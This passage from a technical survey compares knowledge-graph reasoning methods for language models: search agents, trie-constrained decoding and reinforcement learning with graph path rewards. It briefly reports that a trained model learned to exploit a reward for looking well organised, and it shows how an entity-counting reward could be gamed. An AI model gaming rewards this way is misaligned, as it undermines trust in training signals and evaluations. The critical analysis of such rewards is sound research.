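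The position features matter most for the second hop. The question names neither Israel nor Jordan, so its wording alone doesn't make (Israel, form of government, parliamentary system) more relevant than (Jordan, form of government, constitutional monarchy). But Israel is one hop from Northern District, and Jordan is further away.

Because the network scores the triples separately, an error on the first hop doesn't stop it from finding the second, but the chosen triples may not connect. If the triple linking Northern District to Israel isn't selected, the prompt will describe Israel's government without showing why Israel is relevant. A longer list makes this less likely, but it also adds Israel's currency, its capital and perhaps Jordan's monarchy. The model then has to pick two useful triples out of 100 or more, and the WebQSP result with random paths shows that irrelevant evidence can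 do harm.

### Recovering from a failed search

Later graph agents try to undo mistakes. In *Plan-on-Graph*, by Chen, Tong and colleagues, the model divides the question into subgoals, such as finding the country and then its type of government. The system keeps a record of what it has found for each subgoal. If the evidence is insufficient, the model can go back to entities it had set aside.

In *CoG*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such an agent still judges each edge too locally, and they give it a rough plan called a relational blueprint. They build a library of blueprints from the database queries that come with the benchmarks' training questions, removing the entities from each query to leave a sequence of relations. Many questions share the same sequence, so the 3,098 training questions in WebQSP reduce to 569 blueprints.

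For a new question, CoG finds the most similar training questions. It copies the blueprint of a very close match and otherwise asks the language model to adapt one. In a test on WebQSP, the best setting copied only 8.7% of blueprints. CoG then scores each available relation $r$ by

$$\text{Score}(r)=0.6\,\phi_{loc}+0.25\,\phi_{step}+0.15\,\phi_{glob}$$

where $\phi_{loc}$ is the similarity of the relation's name to the current subgoal, $\phi_{step}$ its similarity to the current step of the blueprint, and $\phi_{glob}$ its highest similarity to any step.

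Suppose, using invented similarities, that the blueprint is "first-level division of, form of government" and the agent is at Northern District. The relation for government officials has similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, for a score of 0.54. "First-level division of" matches the subgoal less well, at 0.5, but it scores 0.70 because it matches the blueprint exactly. The language model then chooses from the top-scoring relations, but CoG always keeps the one that best fits the current step, even if the model would drop it.

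When the search stalls, the model reviews the path and the branches it dropped, and identifies the step that went wrong. CoG returns to that step and restores some of the dropped candidates. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find a college that comedian Kevin Hart attended. Plan-on-Graph made 26 fruitless calls at the same entity. CoG first reached a high school, which did not match the university specified in the blueprint, so it went back and found Temple University.

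*VoG* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks every step instead of waiting for the search to stall. The model writes a full plan and predicts what the graph will return at each step. A separate model call compares each prediction with the returned triples, and if they don't match, the planner rewrites the remaining steps. For the first hop of our question, the model might predict a country. If the graph returned the city of Nazareth, VoG would revise the plan. But it might accept a wrong country, because a match with the prediction doesn't show that the step answers the question.

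VoG also chooses how much context to show the planner during a revision: only the latest triples, those triples plus the relations available next, or the whole history. It chooses with a bandit algorithm, which favours the option that has worked best so far but sometimes tries the others.

The table shows accuracy with GPT-3.5, as Liu and colleagues and *VoG* report it.

| System | CWQ | WebQSP |
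|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 57.1% | 76.2% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 63.2% | 82.0% |
| CoG | 66.9% | 86.8% |
| CoG without blueprints | 61.5% | 82.2% |
| CoG without recovery | 58.5% | 79.9% |
| VoG | 64.7% | 83.2% |
| VoG with only the latest triples as context | 60.1% | 80.6% |
| VoG without verification and revision | 51.7% | 72.1% |

Correcting mistakes matters more than any other component in the table. Without it, CoG is only slightly better than Think-on-Graph, and VoG is worse. Blueprints help too, since CoG without them does no better than Plan-on-Graph. CoG's blueprints come from thousands of correct queries for similar questions, and Think-on-Graph doesn't use such queries. Liu and colleagues still call CoG "training-free" because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

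CoG's recovery step ran on 32.3% of WebQSP questions, and 65.4% of these, or about 21% of all questions, ended with a correct answer. But removing the step lowered accuracy by only 6.9 points, which suggests that CoG would have answered about two-thirds of the "recovered" questions correctly without it.

Stronger models seem to gain less from this help. On WebQSP, CoG's lead over Plan-on-Graph was 16.0 points with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, 4.8 with GPT-3.5 and 2.4 with GPT-4. With GPT-4, CoG scored 89.7% and VoG 88.7%, a difference of about 16 questions on a benchmark that contains faulty items. On CWQ, they scored 77.8% and 77.6%. These models are all old now, and current ones would gain less if the trend continues.

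CoG's lead is much larger on F1, but the F1 figures are doubtful. Liu and colleagues list an F1 of 50.9 for Think-on-Graph on WebQSP with GPT-3.5 and say that all baseline scores come from the original papers. But the main comparisons in *Think-on-Graph* use only Hits@1, and Sui and colleagues got an F1 of 72.3 when they ran the system themselves with GPT-3.5.

### What the search costs

Reasoning on Graphs needs two model calls per question, one to plan and one to answer, however many hops the path has. Think-on-Graph needs many more. If it keeps $N$ paths for up to $D$ rounds, each round takes up to $N$ calls to choose relations, $N$ to choose entities and one to judge the evidence. With the final answer, the maximum is

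$$2ND+D+1$$

or 22 calls at the usual setting of $N=D=3$. Many searches end earlier. In their later paper on graph-constrained reasoning, Luo and colleagues put Think-on-Graph's average on WebQSP at 11.6 calls and 7,069 tokens. Liu and colleagues report a similar number of tokens but more calls:

| System | Calls, WebQSP | Tokens, WebQSP | Calls, CWQ | Tokens, CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 15.9 | 7,019 | 22.6 | 9,669 |
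| Plan-on-Graph | 9.0 | 5,518 | 13.3 | 8,156 |
| CoG | 8.3 | 4,900 | 11.7 | 7,076 |

The average of 22.6 calls on CWQ is higher than the supposed maximum of 22, so this count must come from different settings or include other calls. Comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons between papers. *VoG* reports that its method used 57% as many tokens as Think-on-Graph on WebQSP.

Reasoning on Graphs takes little computation to run, partly because its developers trained it in advance. An agent like Think-on-Graph works with any capable model, but users have to wait longer for an answer. FiDeLiS took an average of 44 seconds per WebQSP question with GPT-3.5, and 74 seconds when it used Think-on-Graph's method to retrieve candidates.

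Think-on-Graph can use a simple text-matching program instead of the language model to choose edges, which reduces the maximum number of language model calls from 22 to 4. But with BM25, a standard word-matching program, accuracy on WebQSP dropped from 76.2% to 58.7%.

### Why evidence in a prompt does not bind the model

Unlike a decoding mask, facts in a prompt can't rule out any token. A triple about Israel's parliamentary system should make "parliamentary" more likely, but the model could still write "presidential".

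The model therefore still draws on its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues found that about 20% of Think-on-Graph's correct answers came from the model's knowledge alone, and another 7% combined that knowledge with the retrieved paths. Even with good evidence, a system can answer wrongly. In more than half of the failures reported in *Reward on Path*, the system had already generated the reference path.

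Some prompts encourage the model to go beyond the evidence. CoG's standard answer prompt tells it to use the triples "and your knowledge". Liu and colleagues write that when recovery fails, the final answer is based strictly on verified evidence, but the prompt for this step tells the model to fill in missing links from its internal knowledge and forbids it to refuse.

This freedom can be useful. One question in *Reasoning on Graphs* asks for the home stadium of the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series. The retrieved paths lead through the St. Louis Cardinals to both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, by the same relation. The model chose Busch Stadium, the expected answer. The path to it was grounded but did not entail the answer, because nothing in the paths identified Busch Stadium as the home stadium.

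Researchers often illustrate the problem with a figure of 33%. Luo and colleagues write that Reasoning on Graphs "still experiences 33% hallucination errors", and cite Sui and colleagues. The latter had taken the paths that Reasoning on Graphs generated for WebQSP, divided them into steps, and calculated

$$\text{validity ratio}=\frac{\text{steps that exist in the graph}}{\text{all steps}}=67\%$$

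The other 33% of steps were either absent from the graph or wrongly formatted, so not all of them were hallucinations. This is also an error rate for steps, not answers. If errors were independent, only 45% of two-step paths would be fully valid, but the system could still answer many of the questions with invalid paths by using another plan or its own knowledge.

The 33% figure shows that fine-tuning a model on paths from a graph doesn't stop it from writing steps that the graph lacks. It doesn't show that the model ignored evidence in its prompt. The output that Sui and colleagues print for Reasoning on Graphs is a list of relations, which suggests that they scored its plans. The planner writes these before the system retrieves anything, so it has no evidence to ignore, and a plan that matches nothing in the graph adds no path to the answering model's prompt.

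## What happens when the graph restricts every token?

A decoder can restrict a language model to tokens that continue a path in the graph, so that every path the model writes is grounded. Putting facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee this, because the model can still write a triple that the graph lacks. Even with the restriction, the model can pick a path that doesn't fit the question or draw a conclusion that the path doesn't entail. On CWQ, the restriction roughly doubled the share of correct answers that came with a grounded path, but it barely changed how many questions the system got right.

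The best-known method of this kind is graph-constrained reasoning, which Luo and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper of that name. A small language model, fine-tuned for the task, generates paths under the constraint, and a general one such as ChatGPT uses them to answer the question.

### Turning the graph into a tree

A program starts at each entity named in the question and collects every path of up to two hops. It uses breadth-first search, which finds all the one-hop paths before extending any of them to two. The program then writes each path as a line of text, splits it into tokens, and stores the token sequences in a prefix tree, or trie. Paths that begin with the same tokens share a branch until their tokens differ.

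Suppose the question is which country Ada was born in, and the search finds three two-hop paths (leaving out the one-hop paths for brevity). The tree looks like this:

```
Ada
├─ born in ─ Lyon
│            ├─ located in ─ France
│            └─ river ─ Rhône
└─ works in ─ Geneva ─ located in ─ Switzerland
```

The number of paths can grow very quickly with the number of hops. If every entity had 100 edges, each would have 10,000 two-hop paths and a million three-hop paths starting from it. For WebQSP the trees stayed small, at about half a megabyte for two hops, and preparing one took 0.28 seconds, including the time to find the entities in the question. But Luo and colleagues used a reduced copy of Freebase with 8.3 million triples, a small part of the full graph. Looking up the permitted tokens at every step can also be slow. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) reports that simple implementations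 cause severe delays on the specialised chips that run language models.

### Decoding through the tree

Let $w_1,\dots,w_n$ be the tokens of a path, $q$ the question and $a$ the small model's answer. The constraint $C$ is 1 if the tokens up to $w_i$ are the beginning of some path in the tree, and 0 otherwise. The system scores a path and answer by

$$P(a,w\mid q)=P(a\mid q,w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid q,w_{<i})\;C(w_i\mid w_{<i})$$

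A single zero removes the whole path. The formula doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, so complete paths keep the model's ranking, which avoids some of the distortion that token masking can cause. The first factor, $P(a\mid q,w)$, contains no constraint, so the small model writes its answer freely once the path is finished.

The system uses beam search, keeping the $K$ highest-scoring partial paths at each step. The table shows this for the Ada example with $K=2$ and invented probabilities, with each entity or relation treated as one token.

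| Step | Permitted tokens and their probabilities | Partial paths kept, with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | born in 0.6; works in 0.1 | born in 0.6; works in 0.1 |
| 2 | Lyon 0.2 (after "born in"); Geneva 0.5 (after "works in") | Lyon 0.12; Geneva 0.05 |
| 3 | located in 0.9 or river 0.05 (after Lyon); located in 0.9 (after Geneva) | Lyon → located in 0.108; Geneva → located in 0.045 |
| 4 | France 0.95; Switzerland 0.95 | France 0.103; Switzerland 0.043 |

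At step 1, the model also gave "nationality" a probability of 0.3, but this graph has no such edge for Ada. At step 2, it gave "Paris" 0.7 after "born in", so without the constraint it would probably have written the wrong birthplace. The constraint prevented that mistake but did not rule out the path through Geneva, which is also grounded in the graph but describes where Ada works.

The real system keeps ten paths and puts them all, each with the small model's answer, into one prompt for the general model, which writes the final answer without any constraint. In the Ada example, the general model would have to disregard the irrelevant Geneva path. On WebQSP, F1 was highest with ten paths. Keeping 20 found more of the correct answers but also added more noise. The time per question rose from 1.4 seconds with one path to 7.8 seconds with 20.

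### What the constraint changed

The table compares graph-constrained reasoning with earlier systems. One of them, GNN-RAG, uses a neural network that runs on the graph to find likely answers. The version in the table also uses the paths from Reasoning on Graphs.

| System | WebQSP Hit | WebQSP F1 | CWQ Hit | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 59.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 | 30.2 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 85.7 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 56.2 |
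| GNN-RAG with Reasoning on Graphs | 90.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Graph-constrained, with ChatGPT | 92.6 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 60.9 |
| Graph-constrained, with GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 61.7 |

The system had the highest Hit on both benchmarks, but its lead in F1 was small, at most 1.3 points over GNN-RAG. The systems also use different models to answer, so not all of the difference comes from the constraint. (For GPT-4o-mini alone, the paper gives the same two scores on both benchmarks, probably because of a copying error, so ChatGPT is the safer baseline.)

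Both language models contribute. When Luo and colleagues skipped the small model and gave the general model, ChatGPT, every two-hop path, F1 fell from 73.2 to 52.9 on WebQSP and from 60.9 to 37.5 on CWQ. When they used the small model's answers directly, recall on CWQ fell only from 66.6 to 64.3, but precision fell from 61.1 to 32.8. The general model therefore helps mainly by discarding wrong answers.

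To isolate the constraint's effect, the researchers kept both models but let the small one write its paths without the constraint. On WebQSP, Hit and the share of grounded paths both fell. On CWQ, Hit stayed almost the same, while the share of grounded paths fell from 100% to 48.1%.

That share covers only the questions the system answered correctly, as Liu and colleagues stress in their survey of graph methods. The 100% would hold for wrong answers too, because the decoder can only produce grounded paths. Without the constraint, paths that led to wrong answers may have been grounded even less often than 48.1% of the time.

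So on CWQ, about half of the unconstrained system's correct answers came with a path that wasn't in the graph. Some of these answers were probably correct because one of the models had already learned them, as in the JaMarcus Russell example. The constraint would help a lot if someone needs to check the facts behind an answer, but it would add little accuracy on CWQ.

Memory may also explain how the system answers some longer questions. A two-hop tree can't hold a three-hop path, but the system still had an F1 of 43.8 on CWQ questions of three or more hops, compared with 62.4 on two-hop questions. The general model presumably combined shorter paths or filled in the missing steps from memory.

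### The model still has to choose a relevant path

The constraint limits the model to paths in the graph but doesn't help it choose among them. Luo and colleagues tried several models to write the paths, always with the constraint on and with ChatGPT giving the final answer.

| Model that writes the paths | Preparation | WebQSP Hit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 28.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | examples in the prompt | 33.24 |
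| Llama-3.1-70B | examples in the prompt | 41.13 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | fine-tuned | 87.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuned | 92.74 |

A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters did more than twice as well as a 70-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. ChatGPT also did worse with paths from a model that hadn't been fine-tuned than with no paths. Its Hit was 59.3 with no graph and 28.25 when it read grounded paths from Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts differed, but this fits the finding from Reasoning on Graphs that random paths can be worse than none.

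Even the fine-tuned model sometimes chooses a path that leads to the wrong answer. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents, it followed a government position she had held to that position's jurisdiction, Queensland. That path is in the graph, but the correct answer is the electoral district of South Brisbane.

One likely cause is the training data. As with Reasoning on Graphs, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the shortest paths between the entities in each question and its answer, and these paths may reach the answer by coincidence. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a question about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. Answering it takes three hops: to Gregory's child, to the grandchild, and to the status "saint". But Gregory is also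 a saint, so the shortest path is a single hop from him to "saint". On the four-hop questions in GTSQA, the benchmark that the paper introduces, only 13% of the triples on shortest paths were part of the evidence needed to answer the question.

In the same paper, graph-constrained reasoning found 41% of the required triples on GTSQA. All the triples it returned came from the graph, but only 27% of them were required. Recall would probably be higher without the two-hop limit, but longer paths proved computationally impractical. The limit is less likely to explain the low precision.

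### A grounded path is not a proof

Luo and colleagues say that their method achieves "zero hallucination", which they define as every generated path being in the graph. They acknowledge that the graph may contain errors or lack facts. The constraint blocks any triple missing from the graph, whether true or false, and Li and Song prove that the graph alone can't generally show which it is. Even when the graph is complete and correct, a path can meet the definition without entailing the answer.

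In the earlier example about Niall Ferguson's wife, the path leads from Ferguson to his child Thomas and then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Both triples would still be true if Ferguson and Hirsi Ali had never married, so the path doesn't establish that she is his wife.

Without the constraint, the model went from Ferguson to a child called Mabel Rose Ferguson, and from her to a parent called Alyssa Mastromonaco, whom it named as his wife. The names are wrong, but the two relations are the same as in the constrained version. The constraint replaced false facts with true ones and left the faulty inference unchanged. If the graph records the marriage directly, the same tree may also contain a path that entails the answer, but the constraint doesn't favor it.

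Some indirect paths are weaker than others. *Reward on Path* describes a system that was asked for the siblings of the Greek goddess Demeter and went from her to a parent and then to that parent's children. The paper calls this path spurious and prefers one that uses the sibling relation. But people who share a parent are siblings, or at least half-siblings, so the path would support the answer if the system added that rule and excluded Demeter herself. No similar rule would justify the Ferguson path, because many parents aren't married to each other.

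Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, offer a stricter test than grounding. They express the question as a database query $\ell_q$ and run it on only the triples $S$ that the system retrieved. The correct answer $y^*$ is supported if

$$y^*\in\text{Query}(\ell_q,S)$$

They distinguish a supported answer from one that is merely correct, and from one the system has "reached", meaning that the correct entity appears somewhere in what it retrieved. Hirsi Ali is both correct and reached, but the answer is unsupported because a query for Ferguson's spouse returns nothing when run on the child and parent triples alone.

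This test depends on the quality of the query, which someone has to write for each question. It can also be too strict, because a query that uses the sibling relation would reject the path through Demeter's parent. Still, unlike the grounded-path ratio, it checks whether the evidence answers the question.

Luo and colleagues tried to measure coherence separately. They asked a language model to rate their paths from 1 to 5, where 5 means that every step is logically valid and 4 allows minor assumptions or weak steps. The average was 3.9, which suggests that many paths fell short of a proof. They gave the model the answer along with each path, which may have raised its ratings, and they didn't report a score for unconstrained paths.

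Other constraints might remove some of these errors. Liu and colleagues mention OntGQA, a system that uses the graph's categories to restrict which types and relations may appear. Requiring the answer to be an electoral district would have excluded Queensland, but requiring a wife to be a person would not have affected the Ferguson path.

### Constraining one triple at a time

*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) switches the constraint on and off as the model reasons. The prompt contains three worked examples and a small graph, which has about 120 triples on WebQSP and CWQ. The model needs no fine-tuning. It writes a triple under the constraint, explains in free text what it learns from the triple, and then either starts another triple or answers.

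The permitted triples change as the model writes. At first, each must contain an entity from the question. Once the model writes (Ada, born in, Lyon), for example, the system adds every triple that contains Lyon and rebuilds the tree. This produces what the researchers call a well-formed chain, in which every triple is in the graph and shares an entity with the question or with an earlier triple.

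Such a chain can branch, unlike a path. This helps with comparisons, such as whether the director of *Please Give* or of *Moonstruck* was born first. The model can write two triples for each film and compare the birth years in free text. The constraint doesn't cover that comparison, so a model could write all four triples correctly and still name the wrong film, as one did in the study by Chu and colleagues.

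Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on WebQSP, CWQ and 2WikiMultihop. For 2WikiMultihop, a set of multi-hop questions, they had a language model build the graphs from text. The table shows the percentage of questions for which Llama-3.1-8B's first answer was correct. All four versions used the same graphs.

| Method | WebQSP | CWQ | 2WikiMultihop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 87.6 | 67.1 | 54.6 |
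| Write triples first, no constraint | 89.9 | 72.1 | 80.9 |
| Write triples first, with constraint | 91.1 | 75.6 | 84.0 |
| With constraint, keeping three chains | 91.4 | 76.2 | 84.1 |

Most of the improvement came from writing out the reasoning. On 2WikiMultihop, that alone added 26 points, and the constraint added another 3. Across the three models tested, the constraint never added more than 3.4 points. These scores aren't comparable with those of graph-constrained reasoning, because the researchers dropped every question whose graph lacked the answer. That left 2,617 of the 3,531 questions in CWQ.

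The graph's contents can matter more than the constraint. When the researchers replaced the 120 triples with a smaller selection from GNN-RAG's retriever, Llama's score on CWQ rose from 76.1% to 84.7%. That retriever had been trained on CWQ's training questions, and it slightly lowered scores on WebQSP. Giving the model only the triples next to the entities visited so far also lowered scores in most cases, perhaps because the model no longer had information about where each choice would lead.

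For 4,843 of the 2WikiMultihop questions, the researchers could compare the triples that the models wrote with a reference chain. The constraint eliminated triples that broke the rules for a well-formed chain, which had made up 11% to 20% of the total, depending on the model and the number of hops. But the F1 between the written and reference triples rose only slightly, from a range of 66–76 to 69–80. In the remaining errors, the models either wrote triples that were in the graph and correctly connected but that the question didn't need, or left out required triples.

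The paper's title describes this reasoning as "faithful and sound", but the paper defines a well-formed chain without reference to the question. The chain from Ada's workplace to the Swiss franc would count as well formed even if the question were about her birthplace.

### Favouring paths that fit the question

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Last Layer Logits to Logic*, try to correct both problems during decoding. They call a path graph-inconsistent if it isn't in the graph, and question-inconsistent if it is in the graph but irrelevant to the question.

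They illustrate both kinds of inconsistency with a question that asks for the best currency to have where the newspaper *Akher Saa* was sold in 2013. The expected path goes from the newspaper to its circulation area, Egypt, and then to the Egyptian pound. A path from the newspaper to the Arabic language and then to Saudi Arabia is question-inconsistent. A path through a headquarters in a place called "Arab" to the South Sudanese pound is graph-inconsistent. Even the expected path ignores the question's reference to 2013.

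Their method, Logits-to-Logic, works on the scores that the model gives to tokens before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A small network first compares the wording of the question with every path of up to two hops, and picks the most similar path. The language model then runs on two prompts, one with all the paths and one with the best match hidden. If $s_{full}(x)$ and $s_{hidden}(x)$ are the scores of token $x$ under the two prompts, the new score is

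$$s(x)=\omega\,s_{full}(x)+(1-\omega)\,s_{hidden}(x)$$

with $\omega=2$, so the method doubles the first score and subtracts the second. (The paper's pseudocode gives a different formula, $\omega(s_{full}-s_{hidden})$.) This step is called strengthening. A filter like the one in graph-constrained reasoning then removes tokens that don't continue a path in the graph.

Suppose the model scores the wrong relation for Ada's birthplace, "works in", at 2.2 and the correct one, "born in", at 2.0. Hiding the path through Lyon to France lowers "born in" to 0.5 and leaves "works in" at 2.2. The new scores are 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 for "born in" and 2 × 2.2 − 2.2 = 2.2 for "works in", so "born in" now ranks higher. If the small network had selected the path through Geneva instead, the same calculation would have ranked the wrong relation higher.

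The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | WebQSP Hit@1 | WebQSP F1 | CWQ Hit@1 | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.4 | 63.3 | 80.8 | 45.0 |
| No strengthening | 93.9 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 45.3 |
| No filter | 86.2 | 56.8 | 79.5 | 46.9 |
| Neither | 57.6 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 38.0 |

The filter mattered much more on WebQSP than on CWQ, where removing it lowered Hit@1 by only 1.3 points. Graph-constrained reasoning shows the same pattern. Strengthening mattered more on CWQ, where it added 6.8 points.

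The F1 scores of Logits-to-Logic are much weaker, falling 10.8 points below those of graph-constrained reasoning with GPT-4o-mini on WebQSP and 16.7 points below on CWQ. Strengthening lowered them slightly on both datasets. Logits-to-Logic keeps 20 paths and has no second model to discard the bad ones. The researchers found that keeping more paths raised Hit@1 but lowered F1. They attribute the rise to a wider search being more likely to include a correct path, which suggests that their Hit@1 may reward extra guesses, as Hit does.

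They also fine-tuned the model on a tenth of the WebQSP and CWQ training questions. They say this taught it only the output format, but it may have learned more, because fine-tuning on paths made a large difference in graph-constrained reasoning, where the constraint already enforced the format.

In an error analysis, Li, Liu and colleagues counted 14 inconsistent paths from their method. Ten were question-inconsistent, while each of four other systems, including graph-constrained reasoning, produced more than 27 such paths. The other four would have to be graph-inconsistent, which the filter should prevent, so either the filter or the classification is less strict than described.

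## Can training on graph paths teach a model to combine facts?

Developers can also use a knowledge graph only during training, so that the model later answers without it. They turn paths in the graph into questions with worked solutions, fine-tune the model on these, and sometimes reward it for mentioning the entities on a path. Models trained this way do much better on new questions from the same graph, even questions built from longer paths than any in training. But it's unclear whether they have learned to combine facts. In the main experiment, rewarding correct answers alone produced most of the gain from reinforcement learning, and questions built from long paths may not take many steps to answer.

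### Turning a path into a question and a reward

In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, on questions built from a knowledge graph. The graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical terms and relations. A program picks a path through the graph, and a language model writes a multiple-choice question around that path. Each question comes with the path and a written chain of reasoning.

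One question, made from a five-hop path, is about a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, who has trouble eating during chemotherapy with the drug etoposide. The task is to identify what her doctor should consider most when weighing treatments to rebuild her muscle. The correct answer is that some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus, so she would need effective contraception. The path runs from Ewing's sarcoma, apparently through etoposide, to brain tumours, the cancer drug hydroxycarbamide, pregnancy, and the anabolic steroid oxandrolone.

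The researchers made 24,660 training questions from paths of one to three hops. They used 19,660 for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the worked reasoning and the answer. The other 5,000 were for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a program scores them. If $c$ is the share of the path's entities that the reasoning mentions, and $h$ is the number it mentions, the score is

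$$R=R_{ans}+R_{path}$$

$$R_{ans}=\begin{cases}0.1 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}\qquad R_{path}=\phi\,\min\big(1.2\,c+0.3\cdot\mathbb{1}[h\ge 2],\;1.5\big)$$

where $\phi$ is 1 for normal text and lower for repetitive text.

The paper includes the trained model's response to the question about the girl with cancer. The model chooses the correct option and mentions Ewing's sarcoma, etoposide, pregnancy and oxandrolone, but not brain neoplasms or hydroxycarbamide. If each entity is counted once, $c$ is 4/6, so the path reward would be 1.2 × 4/6 + 0.3 = 1.1 and the total reward would be 1.2.

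The same reasoning with the wrong option would score 0.1, the same as a correct answer that mentioned none of the entities. A wrong answer that mentioned all six would score 0.5. Restating the question would earn a path reward of 0.7, because the question names two of the entities. The response also falsely states that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age", but the formula has no penalty for false statements.

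### Results on longer paths

The test, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions from paths of two to five hops. A model fine-tuned on all 24,660 training questions answered 75.95% correctly, while the one fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning answered 83.62% correctly. Neither model had trained on paths longer than three hops, and the gap between them was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop ones.

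On the longest paths, the trained model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading general models at the time. The general models' accuracy levelled off or fell as the paths got longer, while the trained model was most accurate on five-hop paths, at 89.33%. But the general models had no training on this kind of question, so the comparison mainly shows the value of specialising.

QwQ-Med-3, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on similar medical questions, is a fairer comparison. Kansal and Jha tested it against their smaller model, taking each model's most common answer from 16 responses, and sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty. Their model scored 59.05% on the hardest level, and QwQ-Med-3 scored 49.69%. The two were within three points of each other on the other four levels, and QwQ-Med-3 was ahead on the easiest.

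### How much the path reward adds

The researchers tried different rewards on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The table shows its accuracy on ICD-Bench. All the reinforcement-learning runs used the same 5,000 questions and started from a fine-tuned model.

| Training | Reward for a right / wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | none | 70.86% |
| Path reward only | none | 79.29% |
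| Answer reward only | 1 / 0 | 79.46% |
| Answer reward only | 0.1 / −1 | 79.54% |
| Path and answer rewards | 0.1 / −1 | 82.20% |
| Path and answer rewards | 1 / 0 | 68.03% |
| Path, answer and two other rewards | 1 / 0 | 55.21% |

Rewarding correct answers alone added 8.7 points to fine-tuning, and the path reward added another 2.7. The path reward on its own did almost as well as the answer reward, even though it never checks the answer. This supports the paper's claim that a graph can stand in for a human judge of reasoning, at least on questions made from that graph. (The two other rewards in the last row were for resembling a reference solution and for looking well organised. The researchers found that the model learned to exploit the latter.)

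However, even the 2.7 points may be due to chance. The training algorithm, GRPO, uses only relative rewards, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Only the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer matters, and it is 1 in one version of the answer reward and 1.1 in the other. The two versions should give nearly the same results, and without the path reward they did. With the path reward, one gave 82.20% and the other 68.03%. Kansal and Jha credit the penalty for wrong answers, but the rewards they describe are too similar to explain a gap of 14 points. Unless the runs differed in some other way, accuracy must vary a lot from run to run.

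The path reward also didn't help when the researchers skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. In runs with 5,000, 10,000 and 24,660 questions, combining the path and answer rewards gave an accuracy 1.8 to 3.3 points lower than the answer reward alone.

Another difference between the models could explain part of the overall gain. Fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, while reinforcement learning changed all the parameters. When the researchers limited reinforcement learning to the LoRA parameters, accuracy was 66.75%, lower than with fine-tuning alone. They didn't report fine-tuning all the parameters on the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself.

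### Has the model learned to combine facts?

Kansal and Jha argue that the path reward teaches the model "the logic of composition", meaning how to join known facts into longer chains. But the reward counts entity words and ignores their order and the relations between them. With the path Ada → Lyon → France → euro, the sentence "Ada was born in the euro, which is the capital of Lyon, and moved to France" would earn the full path reward. An appendix describes the program as verifying triples, but the published formula doesn't verify them.

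*Lung-R1* (2026), a system for diagnosing lung disease, uses a stricter reward. Half of it depends on whether the diagnosis is correct, a quarter on whether the graph supports each medical claim in the reasoning, and a quarter on whether the relations are correct and point in the right direction.

The number of hops is also a poor guide to how much reasoning a question needs. The five-hop question about the girl with cancer needs little more than the fact that anabolic steroids can harm a fetus. Brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide are irrelevant to her case, and the model got the answer without mentioning them. Accuracy peaked at five hops rather than falling as paths got longer. It did fall as the paper's separate difficulty ratings rose, from 93.49% on the easiest level to 56.75% on the hardest.

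Finally, the training and test questions came from the same graph and the same question-writing process, so a model could score higher by learning patterns in the questions, such as how correct options are worded, without reasoning any better.

To check for memorisation, the researchers looked for runs of consecutive triples that test paths shared with training paths. Only 1.0% of test questions shared a run of three, and accuracy was lower on these (78.4%) than on questions that shared no triples (82.0%). This is good evidence that the model hadn't just memorised whole chains, although most test questions shared at least one triple with training.

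They also shuffled the wrong options in each question, which lowered accuracy from 83.62% to 82.45%, so the model doesn't depend much on their order. But shuffling leaves the wording of every option unchanged, so neither check can show whether the model has learned the question writer's habits. Questions written by doctors would test this better.

### Neuroscience and chemistry

Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, repeated the approach with a graph of 19,755 triples that language models had built from a single textbook. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on paths of one and two hops, used 5,000 other two-hop questions for reinforcement learning, and tested the model on 1,000 questions at each of three, four and five hops.

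They also fixed some weaknesses in the reward. A correct answer now receives 1 and a wrong one −1. The path reward, at most 0.8, applies only if the answer is correct. They added a penalty for very long responses, because a model can mention the right words by chance if it writes enough. The path reward still counts entities instead of checking relations.

| Model | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | Average |
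|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9% | 85.2% | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7% | 88.3% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 89.5% |

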